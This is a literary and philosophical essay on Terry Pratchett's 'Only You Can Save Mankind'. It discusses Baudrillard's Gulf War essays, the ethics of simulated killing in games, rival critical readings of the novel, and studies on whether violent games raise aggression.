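Joubert also argues that Pratchett is attacking games and the media for dulling children's sense of what war does. Wobbler and Bigmac fit that description for most of the book. Pratchett's own impression, when he talked to Ridge, was nearly the reverse. He said that children seemed to understand that this was a real war "more than adults did", in spite of years of video games and Schwarzenegger films. Some were afraid that it would reach them, which he put down to their being "a bit locationally challenged". (Johnny's geography homework, on the night the ScreeWee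 surrender, is to put a dot on a map of the world where he thinks Great Britain is.)

An author's remarks can't settle what a novel shows, and Joubert can cite the boys' conversations as evidence. But the character who sees through the coverage is a twelve-year-old who plays computer games for hours, while the adults in his house leave the television on and don't seem to learn anything from it.

### Baudrillard's war that did not happen

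Jean Baudrillard, a French sociologist who wrote about how images replace the things they represent, made the best-known claim that the Gulf War was unreal. He published three essays on it in 1991. In the first, which appeared in the newspaper *Libération* on 4 January, he argued that the war would not take place. The bombing started less than two weeks later. In the second, he asked whether the war was really taking place, and in the third, written after it was over, he said that it hadn't.

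Patton reconstructs the argument in the first essay. In the Cold War, the great powers fought by deterrence, so each side built up weapons and information in order never to use them. Baudrillard thought that Western states had come to deter themselves too, and could no longer use their own power. He believed war had moved into an electronic space of threats, simulations and forecasts, much as wealth had moved into financial speculation. The argument was wrong as a prediction about January 1991, when the war began.

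The later essays are harder to refute because they concern the war as a television event. Baudrillard did not deny that people had suffered and died. According to Australian Book Review, he argued that their suffering was missing from the war that distant audiences consumed. Patton reads the title as black humour, suggesting that if the authorities wanted everyone to believe in a clean war with hardly any casualties, they might as well have said there had been no war at all. Patton mentions official estimates of around 100,000 direct deaths. Many later estimates are much lower, but by all of them a great many people died, and viewers mostly didn't see them.

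Johnny could agree with Baudrillard up to this point, but they differ over what a viewer should do about it. Baudrillard thought it naive to complain that television had misused its pictures, because images had never had to be true. In his view, viewers only ever receive information about an event, and that information can always be interpreted another way. He therefore held that the issue was whether to be "for or against the reality of the war", rather than whether to support the war.

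When Johnny says that people have to find out what's real, he assumes that there is a reality behind the pictures and that viewers are partly responsible for finding it. His is the less sophisticated position, but the evidence of this war suggests it is the better one. Auditors at GAO found out a good deal about what the guided bombs had done by comparing the claims with the records. Even the pictures could sometimes affect people. Patton writes that film of the bombing of retreating Iraqi troops was a fundamental reason for ending the war, because officials feared its effect on public opinion.

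Unlike everyone else watching television in 1991, Johnny can find out what is happening on the other side of his screen by falling asleep and going there.

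## What does the novel say about killing in games, and is it right?

Johnny discovers in Game Space that the ScreeWee are aware and that they stay dead, so he has been killing people, although he had no way of knowing it. But the characters most players shoot almost certainly feel nothing, so if shooting them is wrong, it must be for some reason other than the death of a victim.

### What could be wrong with it

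Killing in a game might be wrong because it harms a victim, because it makes the player crueller or more likely to hurt people later, or because it shows a bad attitude, even if nobody ever suffers from it. Someone who relishes playing through a massacre on the last night of his life harms no victim and won't live to treat anyone worse because of it, so any objection has to be to his enjoyment.

The usual reply is that it's just a game and nobody gets hurt. Kaya (2022), in *Vices in Gaming*, calls the player who says this a "ludic amoralist" and thinks that neither utilitarianism nor Kant's ethics offers much of an argument against him. A utilitarian judges actions by the happiness and suffering they cause, so he would object to a game that makes its players dangerous, but only because of the danger. A Kantian objects to treating persons as mere things, and a game character isn't a person.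 Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it made people crueller to each other. A Kantian could say the same about killing in games, but the objection would then depend on whether it really makes players crueller to other people.

The philosopher Matt McCormick examined these theories in 2001 and thought Aristotle offered the best objection. In Aristotle's ethics people become what they practise, so a player who takes part in simulated cruelty wears away his own character. Many uneasy parents feel something similar. Kaya thinks McCormick applies virtue ethics wrongly or too loosely, and it is hard to say what the player is practising. An actor who plays Macbeth every night isn't practising murder, and the player could be practising cruelty, but could also be practising timing or how to lose calmly.

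Bartel, a philosopher at Appalachian State University, attacks the amoralist's premise that anything done to an image is morally neutral. He asks whether it is ever wrong to harm a photograph, which is also only an image. It seems clearly wrong to tear up a picture of a friend's dead mother for amusement, and the fact that it was only glossy paper wouldn't excuse it.

*Is it distinctively wrong to simulate doing wrong?* takes the attitude objection furthest. Its main example is the Devious Super Geek, who simulates doing wrong to people he knows. The paper claims that this is disrespectful to them, and so wrong unless something outweighs it, while merely reading about or watching wrongdoing is not. It then extends the argument in steps from people the player knows to imaginary members of real groups, and concludes that even the simulated killing of zombies and aliens is wrong to some degree.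 The Super Geek example is convincing because his classmates or colleagues exist and he is expressing contempt for them. It is much harder to say who is being disrespected when the simulated victims are aliens.

### From the Fire button to the stolen car

In the first chapter of *Only You Can Save Mankind*, Johnny fires his last shot after the ScreeWee tell him they don't want to die. He isn't angry with them and has barely any reason to shoot. Joubert takes the missing Don't Fire button as a sign that the game discourages reflection, and the manual's count of seventy-six laser shots to destroy a heavy cruiser as a sign that it reduces killing to a formula. Both points are fair, although a formula isn't cruel in itself, since chess books also explain how to checkmate a king.

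The missing button is a poor excuse in any case. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have done anything else, as long as they acted as they wanted to. A player who longs to blow up the cruiser can't blame the designers for giving him no alternative. Johnny did have alternatives, since he had pressed Pause a minute earlier, and straight after the shot he pressed Save Game, which stopped the fighting for the night. But it didn't occur to him before he fired that he might need to stop. Later, when he is defending the fleet, he notices that his eyes and hands are doing everything while he watches "from inside".

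Pratchett comes closest to accusing the reader with the wrecked Space Invaders ship. It has gashes with melted edges, and Johnny can make out what look like floors inside, so somebody once walked about in it. The Captain says that her people sometimes find such ships and don't know what the dead race called itself. Johnny says they were called Space Invaders. She asks if that is the human name for them, and when he says yes, she replies, "I thought so." Humans had given them a name that made shooting them seem justified, because people are allowed to shoot invaders. On a later trip, when Johnny tells her that shooting another ship isn't easy, she asks whether the Space Invaders shot themselves, and then, "Were they doing you any harm?"

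Johnny also knows by now that the ScreeWee are bad at fighting and never learn when to dodge. Pratchett doesn't say why, but the obvious reason from the book is that players get better by dying and trying again, while a ScreeWee pilot who makes a mistake has no second attempt.

The Captain finds it odd that a species as warlike as humans made rules of war. Johnny admits that people don't always obey them, but she is struck that anyone made them at all. "You think all of life is a game," she says. The line is good but not entirely fair. A shooting game's rules are about how to win, and Johnny's manual has no rule for an enemy who gives up. The rules of war limit what the winning side may do and are most useful to the losing side, as the Captain knows from using them to get hamburgers.

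She is equally dry with her Gunnery Officer. When he says he wants the ScreeWee to die gloriously, she tells him that "gloriously" isn't the important word in his sentence. Joubert reads him as embodying a false idea of heroism. Johnny holds a milder form of the same idea at the start of the book, when he shoots at the flagship partly to win the Scroll of Valour. Unlike the Gunnery Officer, who can die only once, Johnny can die repeatedly in the game.

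Joubert also classes the Gunnery Officer as essentially bad, which is too simple. The Captain has surrendered to a species that shoots her people on sight. The fleet is still losing ships, and the boy protecting it isn't very good at it. An officer could reasonably think the surrender was going badly, even though fighting was going worse.

Kirsty's objection to Johnny is more practical. When he says that he isn't killing anyone, she answers, "Then you can't win." She is right about the game as designed, which gives no points for getting aliens home. Johnny replies that he doesn't want to win; he just doesn't want to see the ScreeWee lose. Kirsty finds this hard to follow because she plays to come first, not to do harm, and the ScreeWee are in her way.

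The stolen car crash, which doesn't involve the aliens, has more to do with Bigmac than with racing games. He had enjoyed the bombing on television, and now he sees people he knows in a car that has hit a cement lorry. Pratchett never says that they are dead, but Bigmac's shaking suggests it. Joubert connects the crash to racing games of the period, such as *Stunts*, in which a driver can go off a cliff and carry on from the same place. On this reading, the boys from Bigmac's estate drive as they do because games have taught them that crashes don't matter. However, none of the scenes Joubert quotes shows these boys playing a racing game, and young men were wrecking stolen cars long before such games existed.

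### A promise and a killing

Johnny promises the ScreeWee safe conduct without knowing what it is. Relying on his promise, they stop fighting and set off for the border, which leaves them far more exposed if he changes his mind. Their reliance gives him a real obligation, even though a promise made in such ignorance would normally be a weak one.

Safe conduct also requires more of Johnny than the words suggest. A side that grants it usually promises not to attack the travellers. Johnny can't speak for the other players, who have promised nothing, so he has to guard the fleet himself. The publisher's summary, on TeachingBooks' *Book Description for Only You Can Save Mankind*, calls the ScreeWee prisoners who know their rights. Prisoners don't usually fly home in their own battleships, but the Captain claims both a prisoner's meals and a traveller's freedom.

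To guard the fleet, Johnny has to shoot at other players. He finds this harder as the trips go on, and on one of them his thumb trembles on the button. Some ScreeWee die because he hesitates, and unlike players who are shot down, they cannot start again. If he had refused to fire at anybody, he could not have protected the ScreeWee as he had promised.

The Gunnery Officer won't start again either, and Johnny kills him knowing that. The promise of safe conduct covered him too, since he is a ScreeWee. This suggests the book doesn't object to killing as such, because its hero kills him just before the happy ending.

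Joubert calls Johnny's killing of the Gunnery Officer self-defence and describes it as the enemy getting his comeuppance. Defence of another person is a more accurate description, since in Joubert's plot summary Johnny has to kill the officer after he attacks the Captain. Johnny had promised the aliens safe conduct, but the laws of war protect soldiers who surrender only as long as they stop fighting. The Gunnery Officer gave up his claim to safe conduct when he took over the fleet to restart the war, and because he was also threatening the Captain's, Johnny could no longer keep his promise to both of them.

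So Johnny's killing of the Gunnery Officer does fit, because he knows who he is shooting and what will happen if he doesn't fire. When he fired his last shot in chapter 1, he had no reason to and thought nobody was there.

It is still a little convenient. The Gunnery Officer had locked the Captain up when he could have shot her, and had given Johnny his sixty seconds "for honour". Pratchett could have had somebody lock him up in return. But the scene is less comfortable because Kirsty, who had told Johnny that nobody wins without killing, finds she can't shoot the Gunnery Officer. Destroying more ScreeWee than anyone else in the story hasn't made her able to kill one she is looking at.

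### Joubert's reading and Walton's

Kirsty's failure to fire fits poorly with Joubert's dissertation, which puts desensitisation at the centre of the novel. Desensitisation is a weaker emotional response to violence after repeated exposure. Joubert argues that war games, in which nobody is permanently hurt and a restart repairs everything, become the standard by which children judge the real world. Joubert supports this by citing psychologists who connect games to school shootings such as Columbine, and by drawing on operant conditioning, in which rewards train a habit.

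Joubert can find plenty of support in the early chapters. Johnny reassures himself that there isn't a real person in an attacking ship, only someone playing a game. But Johnny is mistaken about the facts, and he responds with normal feeling once he learns the truth. Although he has spent hours killing ScreeWee, he is the first to worry about them, and his thumb won't move when he thinks a shot might matter. The novel's pair of heavy players would be an odd choice if Pratchett had wanted to show that games deaden children.

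Pratchett's own fondness for shooting games is also some evidence against Joubert's reading. He may have been criticising a pleasure he shared, or have thought such games safer for a man in his forties than for a child. Still, it is hard to believe that he thought the games he relaxed with every evening were making people callous. The novel's opening page, with its missiles and lucky hits, also shows that he knew how much fun they are.

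Jo Walton's reading in her Reactor essay suits such a writer better. She teared up when she first read about the Space Invaders wreck, partly because she had "been unknowingly involved in that genocide". She thinks Johnny learns that things done in a game are always real in one way, because "it is still you who did it". The aliens may not really die, but the player experienced their deaths and didn't think about them. She also takes from the book the moral that killing and winning may not be the best way to go through life, though she admits that she still killed the unicorn in the fantasy game *Oblivion* only the year before.

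Walton's claim doesn't depend on games changing anybody, so it can be true of someone who plays for forty years and never hurts anyone. Its weakness is that it doesn't show that the player did anything wrong. A chess player also really did take the bishop, and has nothing to be sorry for. Having done it matters only if the act involved something objectionable, such as pleasure in cruelty or a complete lack of curiosity about who was being killed.

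### Do violent games make players more aggressive?

Researchers can test Joubert's account of what games do to children, and they have been arguing over the results for decades. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants, whose average age ranged from 9 to 19 across the studies. Each study measured violent gaming first and physical aggression between three months and four years later. After allowing for participants' initial aggression, violent gaming predicted later aggression with a standardised coefficient of about 0.11, or 0.08 after also allowing for all the other available factors. Someone well above average in violent gaming (by one standard deviation) would therefore be expected to be about a tenth of a standard deviation higher in later aggression.

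In a 2019 study, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein registered their hypotheses and methods before analysing data from 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, to limit wishful analysis. The teenagers named the games they played, and parents or carers reported on the teenagers' aggressive behaviour. The researchers used official age ratings to measure the games' violence and found no relationship between it and the teenagers' aggression. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't have detected a slow change, but they avoided asking the same person about both the games and the aggression.

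In 2020, Aaron Drummond and colleagues reviewed the long-term studies, which covered 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They found an average correlation of 0.059, which accounts for about a third of one percent of the differences in aggression. In the studies that followed more of the recommended methods, the correlation was 0.012, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect also shrank over longer periods, whereas an effect that builds up over time should grow. The 2018 and 2020 results are closer than the two camps sometimes suggest. Both are small, and the camps mainly disagree about whether the effect is real and whether it matters.

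Those studies mostly compare children with one another. A Czech team studied a question closer to Joubert's. They followed children from the age of 11 for two years and tested whether a child who played more violent games than usual was more aggressive or less empathetic than usual six months later. They found no evidence of this. Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data in 2026 and disagreed, partly because the team had scored each child by the most violent of up to three games instead of their average.

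Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, defended the original study by rerunning it with several different scores. They admit that some results changed, but no version consistently supported desensitisation. The reanalysis had found one effect that did, a fall in empathy after violent gaming, but it disappeared when they required the relationship to stay the same throughout the study. Lacko and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, but they also found mistakes in the reanalysts' averages, at least one of which readers can check themselves. One child had played games scored 2, 4 and 3, and the reanalysis recorded the average as 4 instead of 3.

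The evidence on desensitisation is more mixed than the evidence on aggression. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed research from 2009 to 2013 and found links between violent games and aggression, desensitisation and reduced empathy, but too little evidence of any link with crime, according to *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*. Some laboratory studies have measured heart rate, sweating or brain responses to violent pictures and found weaker reactions after violent games. *Kill the Enemy*, a review of this work, covers these studies and others that found no difference between violent and non-violent versions of the same game. It also describes a brain-scanning study of young men who didn't usually play, in which violent games had no significant effect on empathy.

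A weaker response to a picture an hour after playing would be far from what Joubert describes, a child who no longer grasps that war kills people, and further still from the school shootings. These studies can't refute Joubert's interpretation, because Pratchett could have written a novel attacking games for an effect they don't have. But they do mean that, if Joubert's interpretation is correct, the novel would be largely wrong about games. Walton's reading makes no prediction about aggression, so a coefficient of 0.08 isn't evidence for or against it.

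### "Even the games"

In the last chapter, after the fleet has gone, Johnny tries to say what he has learned. He thinks there may be no aliens, only "different kinds of us." The important thing, he says, is "to be exactly sure about what you're doing", and to remember that "it's not a game. None of it. Even the games."

The speech's argument works for the ScreeWee because thousands of them are victims. Readers' games contain no ScreeWee, so the speech needs a different justification as advice to them. It doesn't mention what games do to a player's character. Johnny has played for hours and become more careful, and he doesn't tell anyone to stop playing. He objects to the attitude of not bothering to find out. He had read a plea for life on his screen and fired anyway, because there was a button. Kirsty had seen the same sort of message and hadn't even answered.

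This objection is more modest than the one in the paper about the Super Geek, and better. It doesn't imply that shooting zombies is wrong. A player who has good reason to think that nobody is there, and would stop if that changed, is about as sure of what he is doing as anyone can be. Pratchett with his speargun easily meets that standard. Johnny would have met it too on the evening of chapter 1, until the words "We wish to talk" appeared.
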